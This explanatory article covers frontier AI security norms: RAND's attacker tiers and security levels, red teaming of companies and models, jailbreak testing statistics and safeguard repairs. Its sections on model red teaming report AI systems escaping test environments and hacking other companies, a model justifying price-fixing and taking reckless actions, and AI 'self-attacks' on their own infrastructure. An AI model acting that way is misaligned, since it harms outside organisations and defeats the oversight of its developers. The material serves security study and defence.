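# Security Norms for Frontier AI Research: Red Teaming, Publication Review and Export Controls

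## What do security norms protect in AI research, and from whom?

Security norms for frontier AI research are the rules and customs by which AI companies and governments try to keep powerful AI technology, and dangerous knowledge about it, away from people who would misuse it. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Three practices make up most of the subject. In red teaming, an authorised group attacks a system to find its weaknesses. In publication review, an organisation assesses research before deciding whether to release it and in what form. Export controls are laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to certain places or people.

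Red teaming, publication review and export controls are older than modern AI. They come from computer security and other dual-use fields, whose results can be used for harm as easily as for good. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) classed AI as dual-use in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* because both the systems and the knowledge of how to design them have civilian and military uses. A company would guard its models for commercial reasons anyway, but the public also has a stake if a stolen or misused model could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon.

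### What can escape from an AI laboratory

Security norms limit who can obtain model weights, algorithmic insights, and findings that help attackers, and who can use dangerous capabilities. A measure that protects one of these may do nothing to protect another.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs to know the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and needs computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models are now old and prices have changed, but weights are still worth stealing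 because running a model costs far less than training one. The thief can also use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer cannot recall it, since anyone with one copy can make more.

Security for model weights has to prevent theft, because responding afterwards is too late. Frontier weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block than the copying of a short document. Few people need to read the whole file, because most work with a model can go through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. A company can therefore keep the weights on a few servers and concentrate its defences there.

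Algorithmic insights are much harder to protect. These are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, such as the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the earlier one, cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of a little under threefold a year. Over the same period, developers increased the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year. Together, these gains increased effective computing power roughly fifteenfold a year, and a good part of that growth came from ideas that may be short enough to fit on a page.

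Participants in the study's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Locking a server room does little to protect insights, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads all at once. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work needs. RAND has a separate scale of insight security levels to grade it.

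Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. To benefit from the method, however, the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them. The method may also lose its value within weeks if other researchers discover it independently.

Security norms also apply to findings that help attackers, such as a flaw in widely used software or a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Permanent secrecy would be a mistake because the people who could fix the flaw need to know about it, so the important question is who learns of it first, and when. Computer security has a settled custom of withholding the details of an exploit until the developers have had a chance to repair the software. This custom fits less well where no one can issue a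 repair. Brundage and colleagues pointed to biology, where scientists have long argued over how much to disclose about gain-of-function research, which makes organisms more dangerous in order to understand a threat.

Someone can misuse a model's dangerous capabilities even if its weights never leave the company's servers. For example, a customer with an ordinary account might persuade the model to help with a cyberattack. Securing the weights does not prevent this, so the developer has to rely on safeguards in the model, monitoring of customers' requests, and decisions about who gets an account. AI systems can also use such capabilities without a person directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

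Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, blurs these distinctions. A rival who collects enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, companies may be able to stop direct attempts fairly simply, but have more difficulty when a rival buys conversations from third parties.

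### Five tiers of attacker

The protection needed depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing access behind them. The scale rates single operations rather than attackers, so the same intelligence service may mount attacks at different tiers.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Example |
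|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | A well-known criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
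| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state ranks highest |

RAND does not assign real incidents to the tiers, but two that it cites help illustrate the top ones. Operation Aurora, in which attackers used targeted phishing to reach the trade secrets of Google and other leading US companies, looks like an OC4 attack. The breach of Iran's nuclear programme may be an example of OC5. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4-type attacks a year.

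RAND's third tier groups employees with criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though some of the measures differ. An employee has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but may already have permission to open the files the syndicate is trying to reach.

Even amateurs are a threat. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that an OC1 attacker could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or the risks that former employees pose. Such attacks need little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes. RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to attack model weights and judged that eight were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered those eight. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about what the lower three tiers could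 do but disagreed much more about the upper two, so the estimates for those two are less certain. RAND pairs each tier with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes the defences needed to withstand it.

An AI system that attacks the infrastructure running it has no obvious row in the table. RAND's insider has good access and modest skill, while an advanced model might combine an insider's access with the hacking ability of a much higher tier. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, ranked the study of these "AI self-attacks" among the ten most cost-effective projects for the field. Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, so they have a commercial interest in such work, but OpenAI's July incident makes the concern hard to dismiss.

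### The public record of weight theft

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They reported this in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

However, RAND pointed to one clear case in which a leading model's weights leaked permanently, and a second that is debatable. Meta had been sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers when a copy appeared online in March 2023. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. Neither leak required an attacker to break into a guarded server.

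The closest thing to a later theft of frontier model weights is probably a pair of breaches at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that the company discovered the first on October 6, 2026. A criminal group had taken billing information and "secrets", the digital credentials that let people and programs into other systems. Later that month, hackers reached the company's research machines by breaking into a cloud provider that hosted them, and gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase could include model files, but it does not establish that anyone took a frontier model's weights.

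Almost no thefts of frontier weights are on record, but how reassuring that is remains a matter of judgement. The weights are so large that a company has some chance of noticing a theft in progress. But RAND noted that the most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The record is therefore better evidence about criminals, who tend to sell or publish what they steal, than about intelligence services, which have strong reasons to keep their thefts secret. The theft of insights has already led to a court case, in which a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing AI trade secrets.

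### Where each practice applies

Red teaming looks for flaws before an attacker finds them. Brundage and colleagues described it in computer security as an exercise in which outside experts, an organisation's own staff, or both plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage. Sometimes a "blue team" responds as the defenders would. In AI, the term covers two different jobs. A company red team attacks the organisation, for instance by trying to get access to the model weights, while a model red team attacks the AI model itself, for instance by looking for jailbreaks. Both produce a list of weaknesses that someone still has to fix.

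Publication review happens before knowledge becomes public. It covers insights and also findings that help attackers. It can lead to a delay, the removal of details, or a staged release, in which each step gives more people access or provides a fuller version of the work. It binds only people who submit their work, so it does not constrain spies.

Export controls apply before technology reaches a foreign person or destination. US law also treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export", so the rules can apply between colleagues in the same office. The controls depend on where the technology is going and who will receive it, which only roughly indicates whether the recipient means harm.

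Suppose a company's researchers discover a training method that makes models much better at finding flaws in software. A red team testing the company's security would check whether an outsider could steal the method or the resulting weights. A red team testing the finished model would check whether a customer could get it to attack a real target. Publication reviewers would decide how much of the method, if any, to publish. If export controls cover that kind of technology, the company might also need a licence before a foreign member of the team could see the code.

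### The 2018 proposal

Brundage and colleagues gave the best-known early statement of the idea that AI researchers should take up such habits. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors, from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and elsewhere. Its third recommendation was that the field should identify good practice in areas with more mature methods for handling dual-use work, "such as computer security", and import it where it applied. Workshop participants thought one such practice, red teaming, was clearly valuable.

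Brundage and colleagues were more tentative in their proposals about publication. Machine-learning researchers at the time put most new work online, often with the source code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some results, such as those on digital security or on ways to fool learning systems, should first go through a risk assessment to decide how openly to share them, as already happened in biotechnology and computer security. They also raised the possibility of having a central provider give customers access to a capability without its technical details, and of sharing sensitive results only among organisations that met set standards.

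They left all of this as questions for research and acknowledged that risk assessment before publication might be premature. They stressed that openness lets researchers build on one another's work, and that a company might cite misuse when its real motive was to keep an advantage over competitors. They proposed that anyone who restricts publication should state the reasons publicly so that others can judge them, which would be difficult for a company whose research is also its trade secret.

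AI companies now commonly test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and in 2025 twelve of them published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks, as Bengio and colleagues report. Most of these measures are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some into law. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models that were already in use.

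## What does a red team learn by attacking an AI company's own systems?

A company red team can imitate a real intruder to find out whether an attacker could reach something valuable, such as the model weights, and whether the company's defenders would notice them before they got there.

### How an exercise works

Breaking into a company's computers is normally a crime, so an exercise begins with written permission from someone entitled to give it. The document lists the systems and buildings that the testers may attack, the dates, the methods they may not use, and whom to call if something breaks or a guard detains one of them. Usually only a few people in the company know about the exercise, because defenders who expect an attack behave differently.

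The company and the testers also agree on a goal. It is safer for the testers to try to steal a marked file than the model weights, the obvious target at an AI company, because an extra copy of the real weights would itself be a security risk. The marked file is a harmless stand-in that the company stores behind the same protections. It should be about as large as the weights, since a small file is much easier to smuggle out.

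The testers then study the company and look for a way in. They might exploit a flaw in an internet-facing system, trick an employee into giving up a password, or walk into the office posing as a contractor. The company can also give them an ordinary employee's account so they can act as a disgruntled insider. The first machine they reach rarely holds what they want, so they search it for passwords and permissions that will get them into the next one.

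During the attack, the testers record what they do and when. Afterwards they compare this record with the defenders' to see which steps raised no alert, which raised an alert that nobody followed up, and how long any response took. The company fixes what the testers found, and the testers repeat the attack to check that the fixes work. A penetration test is narrower, because its testers look for as many flaws as they can in one system and pay less attention to whether anyone notices.

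An audit starts from a checklist. If the list includes multifactor login, the auditor reads the policy, samples some accounts and confirms that they comply. A red team would look for the one forgotten account that doesn't comply, or persuade the help desk to reset somebody's login. Audits cover many controls and produce comparable results across companies, but they can miss any weakness not on the list. A successful red team attack proves that at least one route was open on that date, but the company learns much less from a failed one, because the testers may have run out of time or lacked the skill.

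Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and some of the most important defences for AI companies do not have one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared 126 measures that RAND had proposed for protecting model weights with five existing sets of security standards and guidance. The critical measures without an explicit standard included deliberately trying to get the weights out of their protected environment.

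### RAND's attacks and security levels

The measures came from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. Its 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, fall into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the data. The other five are eavesdropping and other unusual access to data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, recruiting or coercing people, and attacks specific to AI.

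RAND found real cases of the great majority of these. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners planted keystroke recorders at a Japanese bank's London office. Hackers reached the payment data of 110 million customers of the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system. Good protection against one category does not make up for a gap in another, so someone posing as a cleaner could still steal the weights of a company with excellent software security.

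The experts scored the feasibility of each attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of the five tiers of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. These scores are rough summaries of opinion, since nobody has the data to calculate success rates. RAND then generally placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. Each level also includes all the defences of the levels below it.

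| Level | What it should stop | Some of the defences | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Encrypted weights; a log of who opens them; multifactor login | An internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Untargeted or moderate-effort attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres | A review and penetration test by an accredited outside firm; fake phishing messages to staff |
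| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies of the weights; interfaces that stop even authorised staff from simply copying them; two independent layers of defence | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; attacks by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers | An outside team with a record against foreign intelligence services; repeated attempts to get data out from the inside |
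| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network or inside purpose-built hardware; eight independent layers | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

From SL3 upwards, RAND wants the company to give its testers the system's design, its code, employee credentials and any other access that would let them test another part of it. This access is reasonable because a real attacker at this level may already be an employee, or may have studied the system for longer than its developers have. The testers also attack each independent layer of defence separately, as if all the others had already failed, and RAND counts the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole system.

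At SL4, the company tests its protected environment by running software inside it that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet. Many classified government networks meant to be cut off from the internet have similar tests. One of RAND's experts said that such networks had unintended communication about 300 times a year. An auditor who checked only the networks' design would have recorded them as isolated.

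The measures are only RAND's estimate of the minimum needed at each level, so a company could install everything on the SL3 list and still not be secure against criminals. The experts, who disagreed about the top tiers of attacker, also disagreed about the defences. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operations. Red teaming can partly settle how well a particular system's defences work, but only against attackers the testers can imitate.

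### A planted USB device, level by level

One of the simplest of the 38 attacks is to leave a USB stick or cable where an employee will find it and plug it in. RAND noted that a stick that types commands by itself cost about $80, and that a cable with a hidden chip for remote control cost as little as $180. In 2008, malicious software infected US Department of Defense computers from a stick found in a car park at a base in the Middle East. The incident led the US military to create its cyber force, US Cyber Command.

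The SL1 list has no measure specifically for planted devices, although antivirus software might catch some of them. At SL2 the company trains all its employees never to plug in an untrusted device. A red team could test the training by scattering harmless USB sticks around the office and counting how many people plug them in and how many report them. This defence is weak because it relies on every employee remembering the training every time.

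At SL3 the company disables USB ports for unapproved devices, so security no longer depends on staff remembering not to plug them in. It also regularly searches the premises for unauthorised equipment. The red team needs to find a computer without this USB setting, or get into the building and plug in the device itself. At SL4 the company removes the USB ports on machines in the protected environment or fills them with epoxy. It also bans phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area.

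At SL5, if the company chooses the isolated network, it is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the outside world. Staff inspect its machines, perhaps weekly, for drill holes and replaced cables, and nobody works on them alone. Some data still has to leave, but RAND would limit it to 50 gigabytes a month, carried out on small-capacity storage with several people's approval. Even air gaps have a poor record against this attack. The security firm ESET identified 17 sets of malicious tools that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. An attacker at this level would probably target the approved storage devices, or a supplier's equipment before it arrived.

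### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the equipment did not exist. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, is trying to make it achievable. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on things that a company must plan years ahead. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

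Buildings are one reason for the long lead time. Under the draft, the computers that handle the weights sit in windowless, shielded rooms with interlocking doors, on a network with no outside connection. An inner zone, the "weight enclave", runs only software that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and its outgoing connection is physically limited to a speed too slow to steal the weights through. Larger transfers must go on encrypted storage devices, which may make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

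Securing AI chips also takes years, because manufacturers have to add security features before they finalise the design. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect model weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or tampers with the chip itself. They found that current commercial products don't meet this standard.

Staffing may be the hardest part. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk given the year before, that US government clearances were too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens, and that government-style compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. The draft instead has five levels of private vetting, with two people present at all times in the most sensitive areas. It leaves open whether private vetting can keep out a determined state's agents without government help.

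The draft also covers threats that RAND's study left out, including sabotage and the theft of research. It treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, although this version includes no defences specific to that threat.

The draft barely covers red teaming. None of its ten groups of controls is devoted to security assessments or red-team exercises, though it does require companies to test software for the enclaves and check a sample of chips before accepting them. This gap probably reflects the draft's focus on slow projects, since it assumes companies will add most of the controls in existing high-security government standards. But it would also let a company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit its secure facilities. So far, the draft gives much more detail on what to build than on how an outsider could tell whether it works.

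### What developers have made public

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo looked at the security commitments in two companies' safety policies from 2025. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's policy for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely included no commitment to any concrete security measure or benchmark. Nevo co-wrote RAND's study and wants the government to fund a national effort on SL5, so he has reason to stress the shortfall. A company may also have better defences than it promises in public.

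Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She said nobody had stated this publicly. As a leader of the SL5 Task Force, she had unusual access to the companies' security staff, but her estimate was informal. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

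The SL5 draft lists security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic in its acknowledgements. That suggests serious interest, but the draft says that contributors do not necessarily endorse it, and taking part does not commit a company to any security level. To judge a company's announcement that outsiders have tested its security, a reader would need to know which systems the testers could attack, how long they had, whether they started with an employee's access, whether they reached the weights or a stand-in for them, and what the company has fixed since.

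Common standards would make such claims easier to compare, and some are being developed. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The programme for a NIST workshop that month included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

### Costs and blind spots

Good testers are scarce. For SL3, RAND has in mind testers with experience in groups such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software. For SL4, the outside team also needs a track record against foreign intelligence services, while the company's own security team should number about 100 and include at least ten people who have dealt with state-level attacks. The company and its testers are therefore competing for the same few people. Experts consulted by Gekker and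 colleagues ranked clear specifications for top-tier red teaming as the second most cost-effective project in AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to AI companies.

Exercises can also disrupt the company. An attack on a live system may interrupt a training run or cut off customers, so companies tend to put their most fragile systems off limits, even though a real attacker would not respect those limits. Employees may resent colleagues who deceive them, and they may stop reporting mistakes if the company punishes those who are fooled.

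Thieves could use a good red-team report to steal from the company until it fixes the weaknesses, and some fixes take years. RAND's SL4 measures include treating details of how the company protects its weights as sensitive, which makes it hard to publish enough for outsiders to judge its security. The testers are also a risk because they hold the company's designs and credentials. In one of RAND's examples, hackers used a login stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US government's personnel office and reach tens of millions of background-check records.

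A hired red team's main limitation is that it cannot do everything a state can. It has to obey the law, so it cannot threaten an employee's family, and it is unlikely to spend years training a spy to apply for a job. It usually has weeks to work, while a state's intruders may stay hidden for years. An intelligence agency may also have zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that it collected for other operations and can reuse with little extra effort. If a commercial team fails to reach the model weights, that is useful evidence that criminals would fail too, but only weak evidence that the most capable states would.

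### Should government hackers do the testing?

To address this gap, Nevo proposes that the US government itself attack strategically important AI systems in quarterly "live-fire" exercises. The National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the CIA would lead them, using zero-days, physical intrusion, deception and insider credentials. Companies would have to quickly fix critical vulnerabilities the exercises found. In Nevo's view, commercial testers cannot reproduce the advanced techniques that states use.

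Mitch and colleagues considered government penetration testing both as part of a mandatory regime and as voluntary help for companies. They expected the mandatory regime to provide the most security but place the heaviest burden on industry, and voluntary help to bring uneven benefits with little burden on companies. The NSA's AI Security Center already offers penetration testing to some industry partners, so a voluntary program could build on that work.

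The main objection is that the testers would work for agencies whose job includes spying. A company would show them its defences and weaknesses, and foreign customers might reasonably wonder what else the agencies took. RAND's own list of attacks includes the CIA and German intelligence secretly buying a Swiss maker of cipher machines and reading other countries' messages for decades. Mitch and colleagues found that worries about trust and data privacy had already discouraged companies from joining government forums for sharing security information, which require far less access than a red team does.

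Using a zero-day in an exercise also risks exposing it, so an agency might hold back its best tools and leave the company overconfident in its security. The agencies' findings would need protecting too, and RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. A stand-in file, a written ban on keeping data and voluntary participation would address some of these concerns, but a company would have few ways to check that an agency had obeyed the ban.

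Government testers would add the most at a company that has already fixed the weaknesses commercial teams can find. If Thiergart's estimate was right, few developers had reached that point in 2025. Most were still building defences against criminals and insiders, whom a good commercial team can imitate well. A company working towards SL4 or SL5 has a stronger case for bringing in the NSA, because it needs to stop attackers whose capabilities it cannot legally hire anyone else to demonstrate.

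## What does a red team learn by attacking the model?

Some customers will try to misuse a company's model even if the model's weights are safe from theft, so a model red team tries to do so first. The team looks for jailbreaks, harmful answers that ordinary users might get by accident, and dangerous things the model can do when its safeguards are off. In 2026 this last kind of testing went badly wrong when models under test attacked real organisations.

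### How a test runs

The testers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and to whom. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the one that Microsoft's red team uses. It names the system under test, the person the testers imitate, that person's methods, the weakness they exploit and the resulting damage. The person may be a scammer or a harmless user who runs into a failure.

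Microsoft's testers start from a possible harm and work backwards to how someone could cause it. The same model needs different tests depending on whether a novelist uses it for ideas or a hospital uses it to summarise patient records. A small model that knows little about weapons may not need a weapons test.

The company then decides how much access to give testers. Testers should use the model as a customer would when they are checking whether the safeguards hold. The company switches off some safeguards when it wants to find out what the model could do if they failed. These are usually the classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. A test without classifiers can show that a model can plan a cyberattack, but not how hard it would be for a customer to get that help.

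A red team also has to decide what counts as a successful attack, because a model can appear to comply and still give an answer that is wrong or too vague to use. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, an automated system made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get three Anthropic models to help with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of five other AI models reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them agreed. The three Anthropic models resisted most of the attacks. A panel like this is more consistent than a single judge, but if all five judges lack the expertise to tell a working recipe from a plausible one, they will all make the same mistake.

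Repair and retesting come next. In June 2026, Anthropic trained another classifier for its new model, Claude Fable 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. The repair also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding, so a retest needs to measure how much the fix hinders ordinary users as well as whether it works.

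Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. Anthropic thinks a model that nobody can jailbreak is probably impossible, so the company has to decide how much risk to accept. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for planning a test, including what level of risk is acceptable, who is in charge of repairs, and how to check that they worked. It is best to set the acceptable level of risk before testing starts, because a company with a launch date will be tempted to set it just above whatever the testers found.

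### Who does the testing

An internal team can start before anyone outside the company has seen the model and can repeat its tests after every change. But it works for the managers who want to launch the model. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

Hired outsiders bring skills and test environments that the company lacks, and they have less reason to want the launch to go ahead. They still depend on the company for access, and often for income. The independent evaluator METR has had unusually broad access at Anthropic. For an investigation that began in September 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR read a wide range of records and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. In October the company gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic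 Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

Access like this makes the testers attractive targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its digital keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

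Government testers include CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers trust AISI enough to let it switch off their classifiers, and government testers can draw on threat information that a company may not be allowed to see. After the June episode, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.

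Public programmes invite anyone to look for flaws, sometimes for a reward called a bounty. Anthropic opened one for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers send reports to companies. A public programme can attract people with ideas that no hired team would have had. A small number of reports is hard to interpret, though, because the company does not know how many people tried, how skilled they were, or whether they kept their best findings to themselves.

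A red team's findings depend on who does the testing. Feffer and colleagues looked at an early Anthropic exercise that produced 38,961 attacks, which the company published for others to use in testing their own models. The testers were crowdworkers with limited time, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Risks that took longer to explore could have gone untested, so even a large set of attacks may cover only a few kinds of harm.

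By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both models and complete applications built around them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One vision model's safeguards were much weaker for images than for text. The larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak. The team uses software to test more widely, while people decide what is worth attacking.

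### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. A higher *p* would make 3,000 failures even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.1%.

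A success rate of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 successes in a million attempts, and a popular model may receive millions of requests a day. Statisticians estimate the upper limit on the success rate with the rule of three, which puts it at roughly 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a success. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

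Repetition also helps an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a figure such as "over 99% blocked" can sound better than it is. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic said that the few answers that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make them matter less. A company can also close the account of anyone who keeps trying, but the attacker may have several accounts.

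Even the 0.1% limit assumes that the attempts are independent and a random sample of what real attackers will do, which is rarely true. Real attackers read about what failed, change their approach and share what works. If one of them finds a reliable jailbreak, its success rate may be close to 100%, whatever the average was in the test. And 3,000 variations on one idea are not independent, because the defence that stops the first will probably stop the rest. Varied attempts, and enough time for skilled people to learn from their failures, matter more than the total number of attempts.

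A single successful attack is easier to interpret because others can check it, but it doesn't show how common such flaws are or how much damage this one could do.

### Is it security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argued that AI red teaming was in danger of becoming security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They compared six exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and found little agreement on what testers should look for, what access they needed or what to publish afterwards. Only half led to the release of specific examples of harmful behaviour.

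Feffer and colleagues' criticism is narrower than the phrase suggests. They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but objected to offering it as the answer to every safety concern, since a regulator who hears only that a company has "red-teamed" its model has learned almost nothing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged the scepticism but replied that red teaming can explore new kinds of harm, which standard tests cannot. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so it measures only harms that somebody has already thought of. To test whether a persuasive model could run a scam, Microsoft's red team combined a language model with ordinary speech software and produced a working demonstration of an automated scam caller. This is good evidence that red teams find real problems, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about public claims, because outsiders still can't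 tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that red teaming focuses too narrowly on flaws in the model and is only a small part of what safety requires. Several of the 2026 incidents support this, because they began with an error in the test environment, which a team looking only at the model's answers would have had no reason to examine.

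System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, show both the value and the limits of testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, included two benchmarks of how well models can find new software vulnerabilities. The company's cards had also described its models taking reckless actions and finding excuses for them. In one business simulation, Fable 5 justified fixing prices although it had earlier called the practice unethical. But Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had not shown how severe such behaviour could become, and a reader of the cards would not have expected it to lead to attacks on real companies.

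The best way to tell whether a test was theatre is to check whether it changed anything. Anthropic and OpenAI both made expensive decisions. Anthropic's new classifier made Fable 5 less convenient for paying customers, and OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the events of July 2026. A launch announcement can still fairly be called theatre if it states only that experts tested the model, without specifying which version they tested or what the company fixed.

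### Protection for uninvited testers

A hired red team has written permission to attack the model, but an independent researcher who tests a public chatbot usually has only the terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get past the safeguards. The company could close the researcher's account, which may end the project, or threaten to sue. Researchers who expect this may avoid the most sensitive questions or keep their results to themselves.

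One remedy is a safe harbour, a public promise by the company not to punish people who test in good faith, stay within stated limits and report what they find. Software companies often make such promises in their bounty programmes. But a safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so it does not protect a tester who damages somebody else's system or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

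Legal permission may not be enough, because the safeguards can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal. Anthropic lists red teaming, penetration testing and bounty work among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. It expects to keep blocking them until it can better restrict them to users it knows are legitimate. An independent researcher with an ordinary account therefore gets the same refusal as an attacker. Vetted access would solve this for established firms but would probably help students and unknown researchers least.

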